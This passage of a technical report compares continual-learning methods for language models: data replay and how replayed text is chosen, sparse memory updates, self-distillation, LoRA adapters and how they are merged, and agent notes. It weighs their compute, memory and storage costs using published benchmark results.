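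The replay share can't keep growing. When training drew equal amounts of text from every month, over 99% of the tokens were old by the last month, so training on the same new text would have taken 114 times as much compute as without replay. The model kept its old knowledge but learned current text poorly.

The best share of replay also depends on the subject. On documentation for PyTorch, a library first released in 2016, 50% replay raised the loss on current versions from −0.002 to 0.032. For NumPy, a much older library, it lowered the loss from 0.070 to 0.038. A coding assistant that must keep up with new libraries may therefore need less replay than a general model, though it would then forget some older material.

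Monthly updates needed a much lower learning rate than the large updates by Ibrahim and colleagues. Li and colleagues got the best results on current text with a peak rate 30 times lower than in initial pretraining. Their later updates were about 3 billion tokens each, a hundredth the size of Ibrahim and colleagues' SlimPajama update.

### Choosing which old text to replay

Replay already uses part of the training budget, so choosing the old text better could reduce forgetting without adding tokens. But the selection itself takes compute, which cancelled out the benefit in image tests by Prabhu and colleagues.

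Smith and colleagues keep all past data and estimate which parts of it the model is forgetting. They treat each old dataset as a group $i$, test the model on a few examples from it, and calculate their average forgetting $\bar f_i$. A running average smooths these estimates:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \beta \bar f_i + (1-\beta)\mu_i \qquad\qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\mu_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mu_k/\tau}}$$

The next replay example comes from group $i$ with probability $p_i$. The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly the method favors the groups with the most forgetting. The method drops one new example from the batch for each replay example it adds, so the number of training examples stays the same.

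Smith and colleagues also tested a version of adaptive replay that makes fewer updates to offset the compute used for selection. In one test, an image model learned several visual styles in turn. On a scale where full retraining scores 0 and the model before any update scores 100, training without replay ended with a loss of 54.7, uniform replay 30.4 and adaptive replay 23.7. The version with fewer updates reached 26.7 in about the same time as training without replay. They report that the method reduced forgetting by up to 10% without extra compute across image and language tests.

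In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) instead choose individual examples, using the scheduling rules of a flashcard program. Each time the model predicts an example's text well, the gap before its next review grows, for example from one training step to six and then to about 15. If the model predicts the text badly, the example comes back at the next step. The prediction score comes from the forward pass that training needs anyway, so the method adds almost no compute.

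With 20% replay, a Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 51.6% on questions about old Wikipedia text using this schedule and 46.2% using uniform replay. It scored 43.0% with no replay. The gap between the schedules was much wider for a model with 1.1 billion weights, which scored 49.0% with this schedule and 25.2% with uniform replay. However, the smaller model scored 11.7% without replay, well below the 25% that random guessing would give if the questions had the usual four options. The result for the larger model is therefore better evidence.

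The schedule may not work as well on a full pretraining archive. Atreya and colleagues used about 32,000 old Wikipedia examples, few enough to review repeatedly. An update of a trillion tokens with 20% replay would cover 200 billion old tokens, or 1% of a 20-trillion-token archive. Most examples would not be reviewed even once, so scheduling groups of similar text would make more sense than scheduling individual examples.

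Replay on Demand, the method by Thede and colleagues, also chooses new text. It scores each block of text $x$ by how far the current model's loss is above that of a reference model:

$$\rho(x) = \ell_{current}(x) - \ell_{reference}(x)$$

The method scores each block of text by subtracting a reference model's loss from the current model's loss. For old text, the reference is the model before the update, so the score measures forgetting. For new text, it is a specialist model trained only on the new text until it stops improving, so the score measures how much is left to learn. For example, a new block with a loss of 2.0 scores 0.3 if the specialist's loss is 1.7, and an old block whose loss has risen from 0.9 to 1.1 scores 0.2, so the new block takes priority. At each step, the method scores twice as many blocks as it needs and trains on the half with the highest scores.

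The replay share starts near zero and rises to between 19% and 32% by the end of training. On the legal text, this method used 21% replay and lost 4.9 benchmark points, compared with 5.5 for a fixed 20%. On German, it used 24% replay and lost 5.0 points, about the same as the 4.9 lost with a fixed 32%, and it learned the new text slightly better.

Thede and colleagues matched the number of training tokens, but not the compute. Scoring two blocks takes two forward passes, and training on one takes as much compute as three forward passes, so each step needs 67% more compute than plain replay. The specialist also needs its own training run, which could be as long as the update.

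Training with a fixed 50% share of legal replay, for almost twice as many tokens, lowered benchmark scores by 4.6 points and gave a loss of 0.976 on new text, compared with 0.967 for Replay on Demand. If the team has to train the specialist, plain replay uses less compute in this comparison and retains slightly more, but learns slightly less. Replay on Demand's main practical benefit may be that the team doesn't have to try several replay shares to find a good one.

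Thede and colleagues suggest having a small model choose the text for a larger one. This worked well when a Nemotron model with 12 billion weights chose the text for one with 30 billion. But the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, so the small model probably needs several times more compute per token than the larger one. Using the small model would save compute if the larger model used all its weights for each token.

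### Changing only a few weights

*Sparse memory fine-tuning* adds new facts by updating only a tiny part of the model. It works on models with memory layers, which contain large tables of slots. For each token, the layer looks up a few slots that match the input and uses their contents in its output. Different facts mostly use different slots, so changing a few slots should preserve most old knowledge.

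Some slots are busy on almost any text, and changing those would do the most damage. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) therefore ranks slots with TF-IDF, a formula from search engines that favors words common in one document but rare elsewhere. In its basic form, the score of a slot is

$$\text{score} = c \cdot \ln\frac{N}{n}$$

where $c$ is how often the new text uses the slot, $N$ is the number of batches in a sample of old text, and $n$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose the sample has 1,000 batches. A slot that the new text uses 20 times but that appears in 900 old batches scores about 2. One that it uses only five times but that appears in two old batches scores about 31, so the method would update the second slot first.

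After the model learned new facts, its score on Natural Questions, a general knowledge test, fell by 89% with full finetuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. The model learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods. This is strong evidence that it matters which weights are updated, but the evidence covers only short facts, which a model could also look up in a document.

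Most deployed models have no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to existing pretrained models. In tests on factual questions, sparse updates caused little forgetting, while full training learned little and badly damaged the model's performance on mathematics. The method also scores memory slots by how much the model's predictions differ from a reference, which helped retention when the new text gave only a weak signal.

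Sparse updates save more working memory than compute. Freezing almost all of a 70-billion-weight model removes most of the 420 GB that the gradient and Adam's averages would otherwise need. But each example still needs a full forward pass and a backward pass down to the memory layer. If that layer is in the middle of the network, a training step might take about two thirds of the usual compute.

### Learning from the model's own outputs

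A language model can also produce its own replay text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, prompt the model with only the marker that begins a document. Even a model trained to follow instructions then writes text resembling its pretraining data. They train the model on this text along with the new data, with a penalty for next-token probabilities that differ from the old model's.

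Marek and colleagues taught Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, to a Llama model with about one billion weights. When they replayed self-generated text with this penalty, the model's scores on three knowledge tests barely fell. Real text from another developer's pretraining data worked equally well with the same penalty. With ordinary next-token training on that text, the model forgot more than it did with no replay at all, perhaps because it had to learn another new kind of data.

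Thede and colleagues had better results with ordinary replay of substitute text. The original training data for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, is not public, so they replayed Nvidia's data to a Qwen model with 9 billion weights. After training on German, the model lost 3.9 benchmark points with 32% replay and 10.8 without replay. They used base models and far more text than Marek and colleagues, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

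As with images, training on generated text takes more compute than training on stored text. Producing each token takes about one forward pass, so generating a token and training on it takes the compute of at least four forward passes, instead of three for training alone. Generation also uses GPUs less efficiently, because the model produces one token at a time.

Replay of either kind can still save compute by allowing a higher learning rate. In experiments by Marek and colleagues, lowering the rate reduced forgetting but required proportionally more steps. With replay, small models could train at a high rate without much forgetting, so they reached the target loss sooner in measured time.

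Replay also has a limit that depends on how much of the model's capacity is already used. Marek and colleagues compared small models trained on 20 tokens per weight with ones trained on 17,000. The first group could learn Spanish without losing English, but the second could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Nemotron's 20 trillion training tokens come to about 1,700 per weight for the 12-billion-weight model, so it may already be partly constrained. Marek's experiments used models with millions of weights, though, and the limit could differ in larger ones.

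*Self-distillation* uses a model's own outputs both to teach it new material and to preserve its old knowledge. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the teacher is the model with a worked example in its prompt, and the student is the same model without the example. The student writes an answer, then trains to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of that answer. The training text stays close to what the model would already write, so the weights should need smaller changes.

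In on-policy self-distillation, generating the answer takes one forward pass, running the teacher takes about two more if the example is as long as the answer, and training takes the equivalent of three. The total is about six forward passes per answer, compared with three for ordinary training on the same amount of text. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) notes claims that such methods learn new tasks with almost no forgetting, but also examines how self-distillation fails in models that reason before answering.

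**Google's sleep framework** adds weights as the model learns. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, build on a model whose blocks update at different speeds, so the fast blocks hold recent knowledge and the slow ones hold older knowledge. Before a fast block's weights change, the model goes through a "sleep" phase:

1. Calculate the fast block's next update without applying it yet.
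2. Add a small set of new weights to the next slower block, and freeze all the others.
3. Train the new weights so that the updated model gives the same answers as the model before the update. The training text comes from the model itself.
4. Apply the update to the fast block, and clear the small sets of weights that earlier sleep phases added to it.

In a second phase, called dreaming, the model writes its own study material about new information. The method fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each selected piece and rewards the model when the copy's answers improve.

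The table shows how many questions the model answered correctly, in percent, after learning from 200 passages without being able to reread them.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before learning the passages | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 32.0 |
| SEAL, an earlier method that writes its own study material | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 36.2 |
| Sleep | 46.2 |

Most of the gain Behrouz and colleagues report came from dreaming, in which the model writes study material and trains on it. They generated five pieces of material per passage. If each is as long as the passage, generating them and training on them once takes at least 20 times the compute of a forward pass over the passage, compared with three times for training once on the original. That excludes the many trial fine-tuning runs that teach the model to write useful material. The main results report accuracy but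 not compute or training time, so they don't show whether training on simple rewordings of each passage with the same compute would work as well.

To measure forgetting, Behrouz and colleagues taught a model to translate two languages it had never seen, one after the other. A model that relied only on its prompt lost most of what it had learned. With three rounds of consolidation, their model nearly matched its results from learning each language separately. The result is encouraging, but two languages are a much smaller test than 114 months of web text. The new weights also accumulate unless the method clears them, so the framework reduces interference partly by using more of the model's capacity.

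Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the work on October 27, 2026, though a version of the paper had been public since September 2025.

### What developers disclose

A model's published knowledge cutoff shows how recent its training data is, but not whether the developer continued training an old model or trained a new one from scratch. Google Research's announcement describes deployed language models as largely static, with a fixed cutoff date. A product that answers questions about recent events correctly may have looked them up, so its answers reveal little about whether its weights have changed.

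Ibrahim and colleagues describe two developers that published the share of replayed data they used. The Chinese company DeepSeek continued training DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion tokens, 30% of them replayed, to improve its coding. By the formula above, the 1.8 trillion replayed tokens increased the compute needed to train on the new text by 43%. The resulting model wrote much better code and kept most of its ability with ordinary language. DeepSeek started from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate had fallen, so it didn't have to raise the rate again.

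Glorioso and colleagues (2024) used 60% replay in a final phase of 50 billion tokens of high-quality text. Replay raised the compute needed per new token to two and a half times what it would otherwise have been, but the phase was short, so the total extra compute was small. Both cases show that companies have used replay in large training runs, but they date from 2024 and involve building new models rather than regularly updating a model already in use.

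Developers also differ in whether they publish enough pretraining data for outsiders to replay. Nvidia does, and Thede and colleagues replay it, while outsiders updating Qwen have to use substitute or generated text.

### Tests at equal compute

Plain replay usually won at equal compute on image models, but comparable results for language models are only partial. TiC-LM comes closest. Li and colleagues gave every method the same number of tokens and, following Cha and Cho, chose the settings on only the first ten months. Replay at 50% beat EWC on older, current and future text, while distillation with LwF gave the same results as no protection against forgetting. The LwF penalty was probably too weak, and a stronger one might reduce forgetting but would also slow new learning.

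Li and colleagues did not reduce the number of training tokens for elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and learning without forgetting (LwF) to account for the extra compute these methods use. LwF's distillation needs about a third more compute, so accounting for it would have left LwF with about three quarters as many training tokens. This could only have widened replay's lead, so the result is stronger evidence for replay than a comparison by token count would normally be.

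Comparing methods at equal token counts is more misleading when they score, generate or distill text. Replay on Demand uses 67% more compute per training token, not counting the specialist, and dreaming uses several times more. Smith and colleagues deducted the compute they used for selection, and Marek and colleagues measured training time, but neither group compared its method with sparse updates or the sleep framework. An engineer choosing among these methods would have to run that comparison, using plain replay and merging as baselines.

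The models in these experiments are also smaller than the leading commercial ones. The largest that Thede and colleagues updated has 35 billion weights and uses only a fraction of them for each token. In the TiC-LM tests, models with 1 billion weights forgot more than those with 3 billion, so larger models may need less replay. But heavily trained models may need more replay if the capacity limit that Marek and colleagues found also applies to them.

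## Keeping adapters or notes instead of changing the model

An engineer can leave a model's shared weights unchanged and store new knowledge separately, either in adapters, the small sets of added weights described in the first section, or in notes, which are text that the model reads before it answers. Neither method overwrites old knowledge, and both take little storage, but they increase the working memory and computation that each prediction needs.

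### The size of an adapter

LoRA freezes a layer's weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For an input $x$ of $d_{in}$ numbers, the layer computes

$$y = (W + AB)\,x$$

$A$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $B$ has $r$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns. The engineer chooses the rank $r$ and trains only $A$ and $B$, which together hold

$$r\,d_{out} + r\,d_{in} = r\,(d_{in} + d_{out})$$

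numbers. At rank 16, an adapter for a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 has 262,144 numbers, or 0.39% of the matrix. For a square layer of width $d$ the share is $2r/d$, so adapters are relatively larger in small networks. The same rank takes up 4.2% of a layer in ViT-B/16, which is 768 wide.

In a 70-billion-weight model with 8,192-wide layers, a rank-16 adapter on every layer has about 273 million weights, or 547 MB at two bytes each. Adapters for a thousand customers take up 547 GB, which costs $11 a month to store, compared with $2,800 for a thousand full copies of the model. Storage still grows with every customer, and 256 adapters take up as much space as the model.

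Training an adapter saves far more working memory than compute. The adapter, its gradient and Adam's averages need about 2.2 GB beyond the frozen model, while full training adds 420 GB. But in each training step, the forward pass still runs through the whole network, and the backward pass still carries the gradient through every frozen layer. The step skips only the gradients of the frozen weights, so it takes about as much compute as two forward passes instead of three.

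### Serving many adapters at once

A server can add an adapter's $AB$ to $W$ before it answers any requests. Predictions then take no extra compute, but that copy of the model can serve only one customer. To share one copy among customers, the server keeps the adapters separate, computes $Wx$ for the whole batch, and adds each request's own $ABx$. At rank 16, this adds 0.39% to the multiplications. The real slowdown is larger, because a GPU handles many small, different multiplications less efficiently than one big one.

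GPU memory is the tighter limit. Two 80 GB GPUs can hold the 140 GB model with 20 GB left over. That is enough for at most 36 adapters, and requests need some of that space too. The other adapters have to be kept in RAM or on disk. A drive that reads 5 GB a second can load an adapter in about a tenth of a second, while a full copy of the model would take 28 seconds.

Two research systems from 2023, S-LoRA and Punica, work roughly this way. S-LoRA keeps all the adapters in ordinary RAM and moves only those in use to the GPU. It served thousands of adapters from one GPU, with up to four times the throughput of the libraries it was compared with. Punica reports 12 times the throughput of existing systems while adding about 2 milliseconds of latency per token. Much of that gain probably comes from batching requests for different adapters together, which the older systems couldn't do, so a service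 with only a few busy adapters should expect less.

### Choosing an adapter when nobody names the task

A server can use a customer's login to select the right adapter, but it has no such identifier for a photograph that could belong to any of 20 past tasks. Running the network once with each adapter, as EASE does, would take 20 forward passes per photograph.

Yildirim, Gok Yildirim and Vanschoren, in *Unlocking [CLS] Features for Continual Post-Training*, avoid the repeated passes by putting the whole adapter at the end of the network. Their method, TOSCA, trains one small module per task to adjust only the final list of numbers that an image transformer passes to its classifier. The transformer runs once per image, and every module then processes the same list. If each module had 100,000 weights, running a hundred of them would add about 10 million multiply-adds to the transformer's roughly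 17 billion.

TOSCA then picks a module by entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the module gives class $c$. A module that gives three classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.39, and one that gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has 1.09, so the first one wins. The weakness is that each module trains on one task only, and networks are often confident about images unlike anything they trained on.

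The method adds an eighth as many parameters as earlier methods, and Yildirim and colleagues report that it reached the highest final accuracy on every dataset they tested. With a backbone pretrained on the smaller version of ImageNet, its accuracy averaged over the stages fell slightly below that of existing methods on a few datasets, which they attribute to the weaker backbone. This is a natural limit of the design, because a module at the end of the network can only recombine the features the backbone has already extracted.

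### Merging adapters without disturbing old tasks

Another way to avoid the selection problem is to merge each finished adapter into the weights, leaving a single model. Careless merging brings back forgetting. *InfLoRA* (Liang and Li, 2024) chooses the adapter's directions so that merging causes little of it.

Their method fixes $B$ before training and trains only $A$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Ordinary training would change $W$ in proportion to $g\,x^\top$. Training $A$ changes the combined matrix in proportion to

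$$g\,(Bx)^\top B = g\,x^\top B^\top B$$

So training $A$ amounts to training $W$, but only along the rows of $B$. If those rows are at right angles to an input $x_{old}$ from an earlier task, then $Bx_{old} = 0$, and the new branch adds nothing to the output for that input, whatever $A$ becomes.

To build $B$, InfLoRA collects the layer's inputs on the new task, removes the part along directions the old tasks used, and keeps the $r$ strongest directions of what remains. After training, it merges $AB$ into $W$ and starts the next task with a new branch. The table gives the final accuracy, in percent, of a pretrained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-R split into 5, 10 or 20 tasks.

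| Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on each task in turn, no protection | 58.74 | 46.07 | 34.62 |
| L2P | 64.13 | 62.54 | 57.92 |
| CODA-Prompt | 73.09 | 71.47 | 67.28 |
| InfLoRA with random directions | 72.49 | 67.38 | 56.17 |
| InfLoRA, only avoiding old directions | 75.94 | 74.61 | 68.79 |
| InfLoRA | 77.52 | 75.65 | 71.01 |
| Training on all tasks together | 81.14 | 81.14 | 81.14 |

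Most of the gain over random directions comes from avoiding the old ones, and this benefit grows with the number of tasks. But the gap to joint training also grows, from 3.6 points with 5 tasks to 10.1 with 20. As with gradient projection, each task leaves fewer free directions for the next. InfLoRA's lead over CODA-Prompt disappears on CIFAR-100, where both reach about 86.5%. With a backbone pretrained without labels, InfLoRA's accuracy on ten ImageNet-R tasks fell to between 68% and 72%.

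Liang and Li count InfLoRA's added parameters as $r(d_{in} + d_{out})$ per layer, however many tasks arrive, but this leaves out the record of old directions. For a 768-wide layer, an adapter of rank 10 has 15,360 numbers. The record can take up to half the size of the layer, or 294,912 numbers, even if the engineer stores whichever set is smaller, the used directions or the unused ones. In that worst case, InfLoRA keeps about as many numbers as 20 separate adapters would. However, predictions don't use the record, so it can stay on disk between updates.

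An add-on called classifier alignment raises the ten-task result from 75.65% to 79.78%, but it requires storing the average and the covariance matrix of every class's features. With 768 features, these take about 2.4 MB per class, as much as 24 photographs of 100 KB each. For 200 classes they take 472 MB, more than the backbone.

InfLoRA trained for 50 passes over each ImageNet-R task, while the frozen-backbone classifier in the DuoCL tests reached 68.24% on the same dataset after a single training pass. The set-ups differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a team with little compute should try the frozen backbone first.

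Wu, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *SD-LoRA*, keep the old adapters but allow later tasks to change their strength. After $t$ tasks, the layer computes

$$y = \left(W + \alpha_1 \overline{A_1B_1} + \alpha_2 \overline{A_2B_2} + \dots + \alpha_t \overline{A_tB_t}\right)x$$

The bar means the method divides each product by its overall size, so it records only a direction. Training updates the newest direction and all the multipliers $\alpha$, while the old directions stay fixed. An engineer can merge everything into one matrix for predictions, so there is no need to select an adapter.

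Wu and colleagues support the design with several small experiments. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 separately on five ImageNet-R tasks and found that the resulting weights were closer to one another than to the original model. Keeping only the first task's direction and adjusting its strength beat an ordinary LoRA adapter trained on each task in turn. As tasks accumulate, the multipliers of early directions rise and those of later ones tend to fall, which suggests that later adapters make only small corrections. These results depend on the tasks being similar, and all five came from one dataset, so a sequence such as medical scans followed by street signs might behave quite differently.

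During training, SD-LoRA's storage grows with each task, because the multipliers still change and the old directions can't yet be merged into $W$. Wu and colleagues propose two variants that slow the growth, one with lower ranks for later tasks and one that uses distillation. They also mistakenly describe InfLoRA as storing many old samples, but it keeps no old data, only the matrices described above.

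### When rereading notes costs more than training

Notes need no training. An engineer, or the model itself, writes down a fact or a procedure, and a program inserts the text into the model's input when it seems relevant. The change takes effect at the next request, but the model has to process the text again each time the program inserts it.

Suppose the notes have $n$ tokens and the model processes them for each of $q$ requests. If a forward pass over one token is one unit of compute, this takes $nq$ units. Training on the notes takes $Kn$ units, where $K$ depends on the method. For one training pass, $K$ is 3 when updating all the weights and 2 when updating only an adapter, and more passes or added replay raise it in proportion. Rereading the notes therefore takes more compute than training on them when $q > K$.

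Caching moves that point. A server can save the intermediate results for text at the start of the input and reuse them, which providers sell at a discount. If a cached token costs a fraction $c$ of a fresh one, $q$ requests take $n + cn(q-1)$ units, and rereading becomes the more expensive choice when

$$q > 1 + \frac{K-1}{c}$$

| How the model would learn the notes | $K$ | Break-even requests, no cache | Break-even requests, $c = 0.1$ |
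|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, adapter | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| One pass, all weights | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Ten passes, all weights, half the mix replayed | 60 | 60 | 591 |
| 100 passes, adapter | 200 | 200 | 1,991 |

The top two rows are unrealistic because a model seldom learns facts from one reading, and plain fine-tuning barely helped in tests of Google's sleep framework.

For example, a support service might have 20,000 tokens of product notes and 1,000 requests a day. On a 70-billion-weight model, at the GPU price and speed used for pretraining in the previous section, rereading the notes for every request costs about $10 a day without a cache and $1 with one. Training an adapter on the notes for 100 passes costs about $2. Cached rereading is therefore cheaper if the notes change every day, but if they change monthly, the adapter saves about $28 a month. These amounts are small next to the cost of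 an engineer's time, so the more accurate method should usually be the better choice at this scale.

Cached notes also use working memory. A 70-billion-weight model with 80 layers might save 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, or 328 KB per token in total. Notes of 10,000 tokens that take up 40 KB on disk would then use 3.3 GB in the cache, six times as much as the rank-16 adapter.

Searching the notes and inserting only the relevant parts reduces the compute and memory each request needs. With a million tokens of notes and 2,000 retrieved per request, the model reads a five-hundredth of the text. The cache helps less, because each request gets a different selection.

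A middle way is to train the cached results, so that a short cache replaces a long text. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found that this training improved accuracy by more than ten points over a cache filled with the beginning of the text. However, no cache size met both the paper's accuracy target and its target of tenfold compression. Accuracy also fell as the researchers combined more of these caches. In one test with eight, it was 0.375, not measurably better than the 0.325 with none.

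### Tests of agents that keep notes

Most research on notes concerns agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a search engine or a code runner. An agent calls the model at every step, so $q$ is the number of steps, not tasks. Over 50 tasks of 40 steps each, the model reads the same notes 2,000 times. If the agent keeps its full history in the input instead, the total amount of text the model reads grows with the square of the number of tasks, much like the compute for repeated full retraining.

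*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six tasks, each a sequence of related problems in which experience should help. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure table names. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

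To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem. The normalized gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{with} - \bar r_{without}}{r_{max} - \bar r_{without}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score and $r_{max}$ the highest possible one. A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of 1, has a gain of 25%. The table shows the gain and the average cost of a run for eight of the 12 systems. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them.

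| What the agent keeps | Model | Gain (%) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, which summarizes long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | $38.6 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | $31.5 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves ten | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | $18.3 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | $14.3 |
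| ACE, which rewrites a playbook after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | $62.8 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | $7.6 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is clearly true for the notepad and ACE with GPT-5.4, but Mem0 matched the full history in both gain and cost, and Claude Code's result was within the margin of error of the best one. The sequences also had only tens of problems each. Over thousands of problems, the history would exceed the model's input limit, and a compact set of notes would be far more useful.

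The benchmark reports the cost of each run, using cached prices where possible, but doesn't subtract it from the score. The cost excludes storage, which makes little difference because notes take up little space. The benchmark doesn't yet include any method that changes weights, so it can't show whether notes work better than adapters.

In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) examine how much the answer depends on the order and choice of tasks. They compare streams in which later tasks reuse earlier solutions with ordinary streams in which overlap isn't guaranteed. The table gives accuracy in percent on coding tasks, from *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, a page on Wizwand, a site that tracks benchmark results.

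| Method | Stream with reusable solutions | Ordinary stream |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no notes | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| MemProbe (Shu and colleagues' own) | 66.7 | 43.1 |
| ExpRAG | 62.5 | 39.6 |
| ReMem | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| DC-RS | 48.6 | 35.4 |
| LangMem | 44.4 | 39.6 |
| Mem0 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| AWM | 39.6 | 44.5 |

Four of the seven memory methods beat the agent without notes when earlier solutions were reusable. None beat it on the ordinary stream, where DC-RS lost more than nine points. A team should therefore check how often its tasks repeat before building a memory. The scores measure only accuracy, not token use or storage, so a method is not penalized for reading ten times as much text.

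Notes did better in *SCLATE* (2026), which ran ten combinations of agent software and memory with ten models over 346 rounds. Every memory set-up beat the same software with no memory. But adding a separate memory system to software that already kept its own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 professional assignments with five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The weights stay frozen and the agents keep their notes. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the levels, even with feedback and a second attempt after a failure. There was no comparison run that started fresh, so that figure doesn't separate the model's ability from what it learned along the way.

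### Tokens spent on writing notes

Writing notes uses tokens too, so counting only the tokens that an agent reads while working understates the compute that notes require. In *Metis* (2026), writing text notes took 3.3 million tokens and writing reusable code took 4.3 million. On the tasks that the agent solved with text, with code and without memory, it used 1.5 million tokens with text, 1.1 million with code and 2.4 million without memory. At that rate, the agent would have to repeat a similar set of tasks about four times before either kind of memory saved more tokens than it took to write.

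Code memory saved more tokens than text notes but transferred badly. Agents with code memory solved 53.3% of new tasks, ten percentage points fewer than agents without memory, while agents with text notes solved 73.3%.

*From Memory to Guide* (2026) reports that a memory component raised the pass rate on four long programming projects from 29.9% to 37.1% and cut the main agent's token use by 32.2%. On nine other projects, the token saving was only 6.86%. Both savings exclude any tokens the memory component used.

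### Notes can interfere with one another

Freezing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that it keeps its old skills, because a new note can mislead it on an old task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) measured this on a code-repair test with recurring families of tasks. Over 27 randomly ordered streams, an agent that used every note for every task scored slightly lower than one that never updated its notes. Retrieving only the notes from the matching family raised the average score by 0.063 over using every note and by 0.055 over never updating them.

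As with adapter selection, the program needs to be told which family a task belongs to, and has to predict the family when nobody supplies it.

Good retrieval doesn't guarantee a large benefit either. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) looked at 68 programming tasks that an agent had failed in all three attempts without memory. Memory rarely helped the agent find more of the right files, but it improved the edits. The share of previously failing checks that passed rose from 18.1% to between 23.2% and 28.6%. Including only tasks the agent had failed without memory probably exaggerates the improvement a little, because some of those failures were bad luck.

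### Deciding between the two

Notes suit knowledge that changes often, and they work with commercial models whose weights the customer can't access. They also remain usable when the model is replaced. An adapter works only with the weights it was trained on, so replacing the main model requires retraining every adapter. At ten million training tokens per adapter, this costs about $10 per customer on the 70-billion-weight model, or $10,000 for a thousand customers, not including testing.

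Adapters make the most sense for a habit or skill that every request needs, such as a house style or a specialist format, because the model would otherwise have to reread the same instructions each time. An adapter can also learn from more examples than would fit in the input. However, an active adapter can still cause forgetting, as LoRA did in the sparse memory tests. Switching the adapter off restores the old knowledge, but that doesn't help a customer whose requests always use it.

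Deleting one person's data is easy with adapters or notes if the team keeps each person's data separate. If an adapter was trained on many people's data, removing one person's data means retraining it. The problem is easier to miss with notes, because an agent may have summarized a conversation into a general rule that remains after the conversation is deleted. A team that expects deletion requests should record which conversations each note came from.
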